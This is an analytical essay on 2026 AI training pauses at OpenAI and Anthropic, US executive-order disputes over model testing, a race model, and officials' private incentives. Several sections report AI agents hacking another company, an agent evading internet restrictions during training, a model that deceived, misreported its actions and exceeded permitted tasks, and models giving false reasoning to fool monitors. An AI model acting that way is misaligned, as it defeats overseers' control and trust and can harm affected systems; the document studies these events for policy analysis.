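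Around the same time, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and paused most new product features. Each team had to meet set criteria before returning to its old job, and most had done so by early summer.

### Two weeks in August

OpenAI slowed down after its agents broke into another company's systems in July. It first stopped its most advanced models in research from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, then let each kind of work resume once staff judged it safe.

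A second reason came on 7 August, when OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a "Critical" level of hacking ability in Astra, its next model. Under OpenAI's policy, a model is Critical if, for example, it can devise and carry out new attacks on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. The policy requires adequate safeguards while a Critical model is being developed, even if the company never plans to release it. So when managers paused work on Astra that didn't meet the new security rules, they were applying a rule that OpenAI had written before it had a model that might be Critical.

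The measures OpenAI announced on 18 August went further, and the company wrote that it needed an approach beyond its existing policy. Besides the pause in reinforcement learning, many experiments with Astra remained halted until staff could move them to more secure systems. Amelia Glaese, a vice president of research and safety, said people could not proceed until their work met the requirements, however long that took (Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*).

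OpenAI did not give a total cost for the delay, but it estimated that the monitoring it added that summer needs about 20 per cent as much computing power as the models it monitors. The monitoring continues after the pause ends, and it needs more computing power as the company runs more agents.

Astra was delayed only briefly. On 1 September OpenAI said that it would soon make all of the model's abilities widely available except its strongest hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). The model came out within days as GPT-6 Astra. The Bulgarian newspaper Стандарт's *Най-новият изкуствен интелект прави чудеса. От днес е на пазара* reported that the model would refuse more advanced hacking tasks, such as writing a working attack on a software flaw, and that OpenAI called it the best-aligned model in the world. There appears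 to be no public record of whether or when the largest training run began.

On 14 August, Anthropic argued that its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in its risk report. Four days later, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* contrasted Anthropic with OpenAI. But on 31 August, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused its riskier reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks after its own incidents in July. It had also paused internal and external hacking tests of those models. Given those dates, the training pause was probably already under way on 14 August.

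The two statements are compatible because Anthropic's risk report considered whether the models' growing abilities were a reason to stop, while the pause gave staff time to repair faulty test environments and add monitoring. Most of the training had resumed by the end of August, though some high-risk tasks were still waiting for review. Outsiders comparing the two companies in mid-August could not have known that both had stopped some training.

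### Eleven days in September

On 20 September an agent in one of OpenAI's training runs got around restrictions meant to keep it off the internet and sent questions to a public chatbot. The known effects were minor. But OpenAI had allowed the run based on a safety case, a written argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, and that argument relied on the model being unable to reach the live internet. OpenAI stopped the run and then halted all training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, as Business Standard reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

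OpenAI also decided not to resume training that model, even though the training already penalised what the agent had done. In this one respect, the September halt went further than a pause. The company gave up what it had spent on the run, an amount it did not disclose.

In August, OpenAI said it expected staff to pause an activity if they could not show within 30 minutes that one of its most serious alerts was false. In September, the run did not stop automatically as intended, and staff were confused about whether it should have. Someone stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer had acknowledged the alert. According to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, OpenAI later built Control Room, a system that can cut off a research model's further output within 35 seconds of an order. Someone must still decide quickly to give that order for the system to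 help.

Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reported that training resumed on 1 October with the models' internet access blocked. OpenAI's conditions for restarting concerned containment, meaning whether the gap was closed and whether testers could find another. OpenAI classes an agent's attempt to get around its restrictions as misalignment, yet the conditions did not require OpenAI to find out why a model keeps doing something that its training penalises. Eleven days may well be enough to repair a network, but they are much less likely to be enough to explain that behaviour.

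### The shelved model

On 28 September, while that halt was still in force, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model had behaved more deceptively than its predecessor and had misreported its actions in some tests. It also tended to go beyond its permitted tasks without checking with the user. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on either point.

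The decision immediately hurt OpenAI commercially. The company had planned to put the model into ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex, in October, and its annual developer conference was about to begin. Anthropic launched a new model, Sonnet 5.5, on the day the news came out.

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra but planned to keep the underlying model and give it more reinforcement learning to produce later GPT-6 models, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report relayed in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen 'GPT-6.1 Astra' Over Safety Failures*. In its November safety statement, OpenAI gave GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model it holds back when it needs more time to meet its standards. Chappidi and Singh likewise found abandoned systems that came back in a changed form.

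OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, between two and a half and seven weeks later than planned, depending on which date in October it had intended. Neither the Bloomberg report in Mint's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) nor the Russian-language account in InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) says whether the company built the new model from the shelved one. If it did, OpenAI lost some weeks and paid for more training but kept most of its investment; otherwise, the decision was considerably more expensive.

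OpenAI released a more powerful successor to GPT-6.1 Astra, called GPT-6.2 Astra. InfoCity reports that OpenAI rated the new model "Critical" for hacking and "High" for biological and chemical risks. It was also the first model the company had released with a "High" rating for its ability to speed up AI development. OpenAI widened its monitoring and tightened its filters in response. The objection to GPT-6.1 Astra was that it was dishonest about its work and exceeded its instructions, so a more powerful model could meet the standard if it behaved better on those points.

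### Keep the models inside, or stop training them?

A week after that release, Axios reported that staff at both companies were arguing about what to do with even stronger, unreleased models. It had spoken to more than two dozen people familiar with the discussions. According to Daily Sabah's summary of the report, many employees doubted their company could release these models safely. Some wanted to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and some wanted to stop training new ones. Others thought researchers could still fix the problem.

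The dispute has two technical causes. One is reward hacking, which can extend to bypassing safeguards. The other is that researchers rely on a model's written reasoning to catch such behaviour, but have found that some advanced models omit it or give false explanations that satisfy the monitors. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too* quotes one researcher warning that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully".

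Keeping the models internal would guard against misuse by outsiders, and Anthropic already does this with some models. In August it disclosed that its staff heavily used "Model 2", which it had no plans to release and called a noticeable improvement for many internal tasks. The company said it routinely trains exploratory versions it never means to sell, so withholding Model 2 was not in itself a safety decision (Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026)).

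But keeping a model internal does little to reduce the danger that worried these staff most, as OpenAI's incidents in July and September had shown. An Anthropic spokesperson likewise told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". That is a good argument against relying on internal use as the solution, but it doesn't justify release, because a model that its makers cannot control inside the company is no easier to control outside.

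According to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*, the companies also discussed a compromise in which they would offer their strongest models only for business, scientific or mathematical work. This would preserve much of the benefit. These unreleased models have done remarkable work, including an Anthropic mathematician's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. Narrow access would also make misuse harder, but it would not reduce the risks of training and internal use.

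Only the proposal to stop training deals directly with the risk that a stronger model will deceive its developers. But it also gives up the research benefits, and other developers could carry on. A company could stop for good or only until monitoring improves. If researchers can no longer trust a model's written reasoning, the company could decide not to train a more capable model until it has another reliable way to monitor models. That condition would be stricter than any of the four in 2026, because nobody knows how long it would take to meet.

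When Axios published its report, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had formally decided to end training or public releases. OpenAI said its new safety requirements might slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and that it had delayed the pre-training of a recent model to strengthen security. Some employees still feared that executives would put profit first. Axios did not name these employees, and outsiders cannot tell how many of their colleagues agree with them.

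### Were the pauses sincere?

Toner, the former OpenAI director, called OpenAI's August pause a positive sign. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that the company was making a legitimate effort to avoid releasing misaligned models. He added that without a pause, more of its researchers would have left, after several senior safety staff had already gone. If he is right, OpenAI had a practical reason to pause as well as a safety reason.

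OpenAI's two training halts were short, lasting 25 days in total, and neither covered all of its work. Toner responds that pacing means taking enough time to meet a reasonable standard, and she is right that a longer pause is not automatically better. Whether a short pause was long enough depends on the standard. It probably was for the network repairs in September, but nobody outside the company can say whether it was for the alignment of the models, because there is no agreed measure of alignment.

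A more serious criticism is that the company that wanted to resume also wrote the condition for resuming, ran the tests and decided that it had passed. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, welcomed the pauses as a first step but wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). Both companies brought in METR to review their July incidents, but there is no public sign that METR or any other outsider had to agree before either company restarted its training.

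Outsiders also do not know how often companies found something worrying and carried on. OpenAI acknowledged some incidents only after others had made them public, according to a Reuters report in CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*. People at the company knew in the spring that its agents had taken over a disused German wiki, but chose not to disclose it. OpenAI said the activity did not amount to a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. In September it began publishing regular reports of misaligned behaviour, starting with six cases that it said were not a complete list. Without a complete list, outsiders cannot work out what share of serious incidents leads to a pause.

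The suspicion that the companies paused for commercial reasons rests mainly on timing. Nolan observed that both were reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public and seemed to be competing to look more attentive to safety without slowing down so much that customers left. They had also publicly called for the whole industry to slow down. A brief, well-publicised pause could reassure investors, customers and regulators with little sacrifice. But a sincerely worried company would have paused at the same time, because the incidents happened that summer, so the timing doesn't help much to distinguish the two explanations.

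Stops that nobody outside could see are better evidence of a company's motives. Anthropic discarded three days of training in February and froze changes to its training tasks in April, months before its July incidents and before it could have gained any public credit. This suggests its staff were acting on what they found. The evidence is imperfect because broken tasks also waste money, a model that cheats in training may be a worse product, and three days of training is a small loss for a company of that size.

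The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is the strongest case in OpenAI's favor. The company gave up a planned launch just before its own conference because of evidence from its own tests, which outsiders would have had trouble producing before release. Here too, safety and business interests partly overlap, because a business that delegates work to an agent does not want one that exceeds its instructions and then misreports what it did. Much as in the survey by Chappidi and Singh, a company can drop a project for several reasons at once, and the ethical problem is hard to separate from the product defect.

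The companies were probably sincere about the dangers they found, and they gave something up to deal with them. But in each of the four stops, either the company could fix the problem or it could continue with another model. None of them shows what managers would do if the evidence justified a stop of a year or more and they had no replacement to sell. The hold on OpenAI's largest training run came closest to that situation, because it had no end date and depended on evidence about alignment. To learn from it, outsiders would need to know what evidence the company gathered from the smaller runs and whether managers waited for it.

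## How do the interests of institutions bend the decision?

Agencies and companies have their own interests, such as budgets, authority and market position. The people who work for them may pursue these interests even when they have nothing personal to gain. Political scientists have argued since the 1960s about how much this explains what governments do. The 2026 dispute in Washington over AI testing is a useful test of their theories because officials talked to reporters throughout.

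### Bargains between agencies

In *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1968), the American political scientist Graham Allison explained the US decision to blockade Cuba in October 1962 in three ways. The first treated the government as a single person who weighs the options and picks the best, an approach he argued against. The second was based on what large organisations can do with their existing plans and routines. The third, now called bureaucratic politics, described the decision as a bargain among officials who run different agencies and have unequal power. Such a bargain may produce a result that none of them wanted.

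People often sum up this theory as "where you stand depends on where you sit". A treasury secretary worries about banks and a defence secretary about wars, because that is what each has to answer for. They can do this without being selfish, and both may be right about the part of the problem they see.

An agency can also influence a decision through the facts it supplies. In 1962 President Kennedy and most of his advisers at first preferred a limited air strike on the Soviet missiles in Cuba. An Air Force general told Kennedy that he could guarantee no more than 90 per cent success, and Kennedy stayed with the blockade. The Air Force had adapted its plan from one for a massive attack, partly because American manuals classed the missiles as "mobile". A closer look the following week showed that moving the missiles took six days. Schub argues in *Informing the Leader* that leaders short of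 time rely on advisers to collect information, so an adviser's post affects both what the leader hears and how certain it sounds.

In *Are Bureaucracies Important?*, Krasner (1972) objected that the president chooses most of the people who do the bargaining, decides whom to listen to, and can dismiss those who disagree with him. During the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy relied on his brother Robert, whose post gave him no claim to a role, and overruled his advisers when they decided to bomb an anti-aircraft site in Cuba. Officials also often took positions that didn't match their departments' interests. In 1966 and 1967 the secretary of defence argued for diplomacy in Vietnam, while the secretary of state defended the military. Krasner thought the theory dangerous as well as misleading, because it lets presidents blame the bureaucracy for their own choices. But he accepted that agencies can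 settle a matter themselves when the president ignores it.

Jonathan Bendor and Thomas Hammond argued in 1992 that Allison's theory neglects hierarchy, since a president is the other officials' boss and not just one more bargainer. They also argued that the theory is hard to prove wrong, because it includes so many factors (officials' posts, personalities, ambitions, bargaining skills and the procedures they work under) that it can explain almost any outcome afterwards. A fair test therefore has to predict each official's stance from the agency's mission alone, and then check what the official did.

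### The order Trump put off

After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, officials from several departments began negotiating an executive order on testing frontier models. Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (2026) described a dispute over whether the Commerce Department or the national security agencies should run the tests. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) cites a *Washington Post* report that Commerce wanted its own Center for AI Standards and Innovation to keep the lead, while the intelligence agencies wanted to run the tests themselves. Each side took the position its mission would predict. The intelligence agencies also had a reasonable case, because the centre's experts did not necessarily have access to classified information about threats.

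The draft order invited companies to give security agencies access to their most advanced models up to 90 days before release. Trump was due to sign it on 21 May, and some company executives were travelling to the ceremony when he postponed it. David Sacks, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg had phoned him over the previous day. Trump told reporters that he disliked parts of the order and did not want to endanger the American lead over China.

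Sacks had stepped down as Trump's AI adviser in March but still co-chaired a presidential advisory council. Three officials had briefed him on the draft, and he at first signalled that he could accept it, according to The Decoder's *Trump pulls AI safety order after last-minute calls*. He then told Trump that a voluntary review could become compulsory in practice and that a later administration might abuse it. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, and Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, were surprised and unhappy, according to Mint's *Inside the White House tussle to sway Trump on AI*.

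This episode supports Krasner's argument, because Trump decided whose calls to take. Officials had bargained for weeks, but a few men who ran no government agency undid the result in a day by phoning him.

Company interests explain the calls less well than they seem to. Musk and Zuckerberg both run companies that develop advanced models, so resistance to a 90-day review is easy to understand. But Anthropic and OpenAI do too, and both had indicated that they favoured the order. Their interests may explain this too, because officials were already controlling who could use Mythos, and a company under informal control may gain from a written procedure. But this also illustrates Bendor and Hammond's complaint, because someone could have found an equally good explanation if the companies had taken the opposite side.

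Sacks's warning about compulsion was partly right. Within weeks the government had forced Anthropic's models off the market and asked OpenAI to limit a release. Officials did both without using the review Sacks had objected to, so stopping the order would not have prevented either.

### The order he signed

Trump signed a revised order on 2 June, after Wiles and Bessent persuaded him to accept a more limited version. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, found two notable changes. The period of government access fell from 90 days to 30, and the secretary of commerce joined the list of officials whom the lead agencies must consult. Sean Cooksey, a BGR director and former counsel to Vice President Vance, wrote that Sacks may have won on timing but lost overall.

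*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in the Federal Register, reads much like a treaty dividing authority between departments. The Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency design the review of AI models, but they must consult the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the Commerce Department. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models the review covers.

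Trump alone decided whether there would be an order, so Krasner explains its date better than Allison does. Allison better explains the order's contents, since the agencies had written most of what Trump eventually signed, and a president who can stop a policy may still have little time to redesign it.

Critics disagreed about whether the order was too weak or too strong. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) quoted Senator Bernie Sanders as saying it did "almost nothing to protect Americans". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called it a win for the "military-industrial complex" and doubted that companies would really be free to refuse. The review also exempts open models, including many from China, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). An executive whose company had heard about the policy from officials told the newspaper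 that this made no sense, because open models can be just as dangerous. The objection is strong because nobody can recall a model once its weights are public.

CBS News reported that the administration finished the details of the review in August but had not published them by 10 September. A company could therefore know that the review existed but be unable to show the public what it required.

### Who controls the testers?

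In June, Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and other officials told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to stop publishing its assessments while the administration put the order into effect. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reported that some officials were resentful because they thought the order gave a new group work that the centre was already doing. OpenAI urged the administration to preserve the centre's role. A White House spokeswoman said everyone was working closely together.

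By November the centre had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but no permanent director. Two former officials said the administration had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*. The White House did not answer AP's specific questions about the centre. Trump had meanwhile put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force.

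The new arrangement could help the centre, which receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Closer ties to the president might bring it more money and attention, and a tester whose results reach the president quickly could be more useful in an emergency. Critics fear that officials will soften or suppress findings that embarrass the AI industry. They have not shown that anyone has done so, but outsiders cannot check without published reports. A White House office could receive the results without controlling what the centre publishes, which would keep most of the benefit.

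### Where an agency's mission predicts an official's position

The table compares what each job would lead one to expect with what the official did.

| Official | Prediction from the job | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Scott Bessent, Treasury | Protect the banks from cyberattacks | He pressed for more oversight of models |
| Leaders of the intelligence agencies | Move testing into classified settings | They sought control of the tests |
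| Howard Lutnick, Commerce | Help American companies sell, and protect the department's role | Commerce fought to keep the testing centre's lead; he later restricted Anthropic's models |
| Sean Cairncross, national cyber director | Press for stronger security | He did, but clashed with Bessent, who wanted the same |
| Kevin Hassett, National Economic Council | Resist rules that could slow growth | He suggested approving models "just like an FDA drug", then retreated |
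| Susie Wiles, chief of staff | None, since she runs no agency | She criticised Hassett's idea, then backed more oversight |

An institution's mission best predicts the positions of Bessent and the intelligence agencies. It predicts the wrong position for Hassett, at least at first. It predicts two opposite positions for Lutnick, because his department both promotes and restricts exports. The dispute between Cairncross and Bessent was about authority. According to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026), Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved, while Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross lacked urgency.

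The same ambiguity appeared in November, when Bessent publicly criticised Commerce for being too soft on exports of AI chips to China, though a treasury secretary might as easily have wanted calm trade with the country. *Nvidia turmoil exposes growing rift inside Trump's White House* (Waldvogel, Cook and Lerman, 2026) reports that Trump declined to settle the matter, saying "I understand both sides of it" on the day his staff had ordered Commerce to crack down.

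An official's job therefore predicts fairly well which danger they will mention first and which agency they want in charge, but much less well whether they want to stop a particular model.

Institutional interests also explain little about the president's decisions. Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* (2026) reported that senior officials met almost daily over the summer to plan safeguards. One proposal was an industry-funded regulator, similar to the body that American stockbrokers pay to police them. According to The Daily Beast's *Major White House Split Leaks as Aides Freak Out*, Trump rejected it on the advice of Musk, Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, and wrote that the only control AI needed was a strong and smart president. In Axios' *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* (2026), a White House spokesperson had earlier dismissed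 reports of a rift between the Commerce Department and the White House science office as "fake news". But in October, Curi's *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (2026) still described a Cabinet of "fiercely divided" factions that Trump's new task force would have to reconcile.

### A race between developers

Competition can push companies towards danger even without pressure from officials. In the 2013 paper *Racing to the Precipice*, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built a simple mathematical model of how this happens.

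In one model, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, a random number between 0 and some maximum, μ. Each also chooses a safety level, s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete precautions. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's system then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

Each team values its own safe win at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe win at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. Enmity ranges from e = 0, where a team is just as happy for a rival to win safely as to do so itself, to e = 1, where it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

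Each team picks the safety level that is best for it, given what the others pick. With n teams, the choice depends on what they know:

- If no team knows any capability, even its own, each chooses s = μ ÷ (n × e).
- If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses s = c ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × e).
- If every team knows every capability, the leader chooses s = its lead over the second team ÷ e.

Where a formula gives more than 1, the team chooses 1. The table uses μ = 2, so a large advantage in capability can outweigh even complete precautions.

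| Teams and enmity | Chance of disaster if nobody knows any capability | If each knows only its own | If all know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

(When all capabilities are known and e is below 1, the teams could settle on several different outcomes. The table uses the safest.)

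Extra teams raise the risk because a team's precautions matter only if it wins. With four rivals instead of one, a team wins less often, so it gives up less by cutting precautions. Enmity raises the risk because a team that dreads a rival's victory will accept more danger to prevent it. Knowledge of rivals' progress can raise the risk because a leading team that sees a close rival must cut its precautions, or the rival would cut its own and overtake it.

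Knowing rivals' capabilities can sometimes lower the risk, because a team that can see it is far ahead can be more careful. If μ is 1 instead of 2, with two teams and e = 0.5, the risk is 56 per cent when each team knows only its own capability and 42 per cent when each also knows the other's.

The percentages depend on the assumption that a team without precautions is certain to cause a disaster, so they are not forecasts. Real companies also release a series of AI systems rather than racing once for a single prize, and customers may avoid a product that misbehaves. The race model is more useful for showing which changes make a race more dangerous. It considers only knowledge of capability, not of precautions, so it is not an argument against companies publishing how they keep their AI systems safe.

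### Calls for common limits

By the summer of 2026, many people inside the race were describing it in similar terms. In July, the statement "Pacing the Frontier" said that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". Nolan reported that the signers included Anthropic's Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Meta's chief scientist. According to Axios, Sam Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording and that he had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials. On 4 June, Anthropic had become the first leading developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause.

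One of the signers' main worries was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors faster than people can understand or control them. The signers want companies to be able to slow down later, which requires a way for companies to check that their rivals are slowing down too. In the race model, an agreement on a minimum safety level would remove the advantage of cutting corners, but only if it could be enforced.

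OpenAI went further in September. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Chris Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, called for shared standards on when development should slow or stop (Lehane, 2026). He wrote that if companies could not meet a safety standard without slowing down, the standard should come first. He also cited a recent essay in which Pachocki called for "extreme caution" about the rapid rise of machine intelligence. OpenAI wanted Congress to make national safety requirements compulsory, and offered to start on voluntary standards with other developers in the meantime.

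A common limit is meant to make restraint less of a competitive disadvantage, so OpenAI's interest in binding its rivals does not count against the proposal. A better reason for caution is that companies writing the standard could make it too easy to meet. Competitors who agree among themselves to hold back products may also break antitrust law, which gives them good reason to want the government involved.

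In September, Trump asked leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. AP noted that the administration had not said how it would monitor the companies. Without monitoring, a company has little assurance that its competitors will keep to the pact.

### What a company can gain by pausing alone

Even in the model, the company in front can use some of its lead for safety, and the last of the three formulas gives the amount. A company that is six months ahead can pause for three and still be in front, so some people go too far when they conclude from the race that stopping first achieves nothing. The argument for stopping first is much weaker for a company in second place, or for a leader that has already used up its advantage.

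A company that pauses alone also prevents its own accidents. After the July intrusion into Hugging Face, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the prototype mostly responsible and restricted researchers' access to it. That removed one source of danger regardless of what other companies did. The race model leaves out this benefit because it counts only harm from the winning team's system, but a real company can cause damage from any position in the race.

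There is little evidence that one company's pause leads others to pause. OpenAI was already preparing its own restricted release when Anthropic limited Mythos Preview, and Anthropic paused training in the summer after incidents of its own. A pause may still influence other companies by showing that a company can withstand one. OpenAI's two-week pause in August delayed Astra only briefly, which makes it harder for another company to claim that two weeks would ruin it, but no company has yet shown that it could withstand a six-month pause.

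### The rising price of stopping

A long stop would be expensive partly because companies such as Anthropic have already committed to paying for vast amounts of computing power. Suppose a company must pay $52 billion a year, an invented figure, whether or not it uses the computers. Each week they sat idle would cost it $1 billion. A pause in training would waste less than that if the company used some of the computers to serve customers. But if it withdrew its main product, it would lose the income that pays for them.

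The share listings that OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly planning would add to the pressure to keep going, because new shareholders will pay a price that assumes growth. A stop could then lower the value of the shares and make it harder to raise money for the next model. Listing could also help a cautious chief executive a little, because a company has to warn investors about serious risks before it sells them shares. If it says plainly that it may halt a model for safety, investors will find it harder to complain when it does.

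A president who ordered a long halt across the AI industry would have to expect falling share prices and angry savers, while nobody would see the disaster that the halt had prevented. Axios reported that roughly 40 per cent of the American stock market was tied to expectations about AI, and that a record one-third of US wealth depended on those shares. Such figures depend on which companies one counts.

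The government also uses the models it may need to stop. The June order directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain cybersecurity tools, including frontier models where appropriate. Each new user is another reason not to withdraw a model. The armed forces are also adopting models quickly. A defence official told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the Pentagon had recently integrated a version of Google's Gemini within four days of its commercial release.

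Pentagon officials said they had kept immediate access to the most advanced systems despite the ban on Anthropic. This suggests that the government depends on the industry more than on any one company. It can stop a single developer as long as the others carry on, but a halt across the industry would leave it without a substitute. The government therefore loses least by stopping one company alone, which is the kind of stop companies fear most, and would lose most under a common limit that eased the race.

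## How do personal interests and past commitments bend the decision?

The people who decide about a dangerous project have their own careers, savings and reputations. A private payoff is what the person making a decision gains or loses from it, as distinct from what everyone gains or loses. When the two differ, a leader can judge the danger correctly and still make the wrong choice.

### The same project with private payoffs

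The invented project described earlier had a 10 per cent chance of a dangerous flaw. For everyone taken together, deploying it untested had an expected value of −110, and testing it first was the best option. Now suppose the decision belongs to an official who gains 10 in standing and career prospects if the system works and loses 20 if it fails.

Official's expected payoff from deploying = (0.9 × 10) − (0.1 × 20) = +7

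This official would rather deploy the system untested than shut the project down. A colleague who agrees completely about the evidence, but would get no credit for a success and would lose the same 20 after a failure, has an expected payoff of −2 and blocks the project.

| Whose payoffs | If sound | If flawed | Deploy untested | Test, then deploy if it passes | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
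| Everyone's | +100 | −2,000 | −110 | +41 | Test first |
| Official who shares in the success | +10 | −20 | +7 | +7.7 | Test first, unless delay costs the official more than 0.7 |
| Official who gets no credit | 0 | −20 | −2 | −0.4 | Shut down |
| Official who gets a little credit | +1 | −20 | −1.1 | +0.41 | Test first |

(Shutting down is worth 0 in every row. The figures leave out the cost of the test and of any delay.)

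The test catches 80 per cent of flaws and raises everyone's combined payoff by 151 compared with untested deployment, but it raises the payoff of the official who shares in the success by only 0.7. A missed announcement or an impatient minister could easily reduce that official's payoff by more than that, in which case the test doesn't happen.

The official who gets no credit for success blocks the project even after a clean test, because there is still some chance of a flaw and the official gains nothing from deployment. The official who gets a little credit chooses well, because a personal gain of 1 and loss of 20 are in the same proportion as the public gain and loss. So private stakes do no harm in themselves if they are in roughly the right proportion, but they seldom are. The official who gains 10 from success would find untested deployment attractive unless the feared loss was more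 than 90, and anyone who expects to have changed jobs before a flaw appears has less to fear.

### Fear of blame

The political scientist Kent Weaver argued in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (1986) that politicians usually care more about escaping blame than earning credit, because voters react more strongly to losses than to equal gains. His examples of how they escape it include passing the decision to someone else, finding a scapegoat, and spending more on a failing policy to delay admitting that it has failed. In *The Blame Game* (2011), Christopher Hood sorted such methods into three kinds: arguing about what happened, arranging for someone else to be responsible, and following procedures that leave nobody exposed.

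A regulator has particular reason to fear visible harm. If a medicines agency approves a drug that kills 100 people, reporters can find their families and the official who signed the approval. If the agency delays a good drug and 100 people die waiting, hardly any of their families will know that the drug would have saved them. An AI regulator who blocks a useful model is in much the same position as the agency that delays a good drug, and resembles the official in the table who gets no credit.

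Fear of blame does not always favour caution, though. People who depend on a model complain as soon as it is withdrawn, as users of Fable 5 did in June, but nobody sees the attacks that the withdrawal prevents. An official may also expect to be blamed for letting China take the lead. Whether fear of blame leads to caution depends on which bad outcome the public would notice and whom it would hold responsible.

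Fear of blame can make officials favor further testing even when the results could not change the decision, because they can later say that experts had looked at the system. But removing blame altogether would be worse, since an official who could gain from success and had nothing to lose from failure would have little personal reason not to deploy a dangerous system.

### Putting more into a failing course

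Escalation of commitment means putting more into a failing course of action because one chose it. In the standard experiment, reported in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (Staw, 1976), 240 business students played an executive dividing a company's research money. Some chose which of two divisions should receive an extra $10 million. They then saw five years of invented results, in which the chosen division had done either well or badly, and divided another $20 million between the two. Other students were told that a previous executive had made the first choice, and they divided only the $20 million.

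Students who had themselves picked a division that then did badly gave it about $13 million on average. The other three groups gave the previously chosen division between about $8 million and $9.5 million. Students who had inherited someone else's bad choice gave much less than those who had made the choice themselves, so the hope of rescuing a weak division cannot explain the whole difference.

Whyte (1993) summarises the usual explanation for continued spending on a failing project. People want to prove to themselves and others that they are competent, so they spend more to make their earlier decision pay off. Another possibility is that people facing a certain loss will gamble to avoid it, whether or not they chose the project.

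Later attempts to repeat the result have been less clear. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in a public atlas of repeated studies, lists a failed replication by Białek and colleagues in 2021 and a mixed result by Schultze and Schulz-Hardt in 2022. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), which followed a plan registered in advance, found partial support. A 2012 meta-analysis of several decades of studies, by Dustin Sleesman and colleagues, found that personal responsibility increased escalation, as did other factors such as the amount already spent. The effect is probably real, but it may not appear in every manager.

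Most of this research used students and imaginary money, but Dunegan tested two of the recommended remedies in a working organisation. He found support, under some conditions, for giving the later decision to someone who had not made the first, but no support for reducing the project's risk of failure.

Escalation matters most when the evidence is already bad. Suppose the official in the table who gets a little credit had personally launched the project and would lose 2 in reputation by ending it. If no test is available, deploying is worth −1.1 to this official and shutting down is now worth −2. The official therefore deploys a system that should be shut down, even though their payoffs were otherwise well balanced.

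Persisting with a project can be reasonable, since the person who chose it may know more about its prospects than a newcomer does. Money already spent is no reason to continue, but a project may be worth finishing if it needs only a little more money. People can also give up what they have invested, as OpenAI did when it abandoned a training run in September 2026. And someone can become committed to stopping a project, for instance by announcing publicly that a ban is final.

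### Advice from people with something to gain

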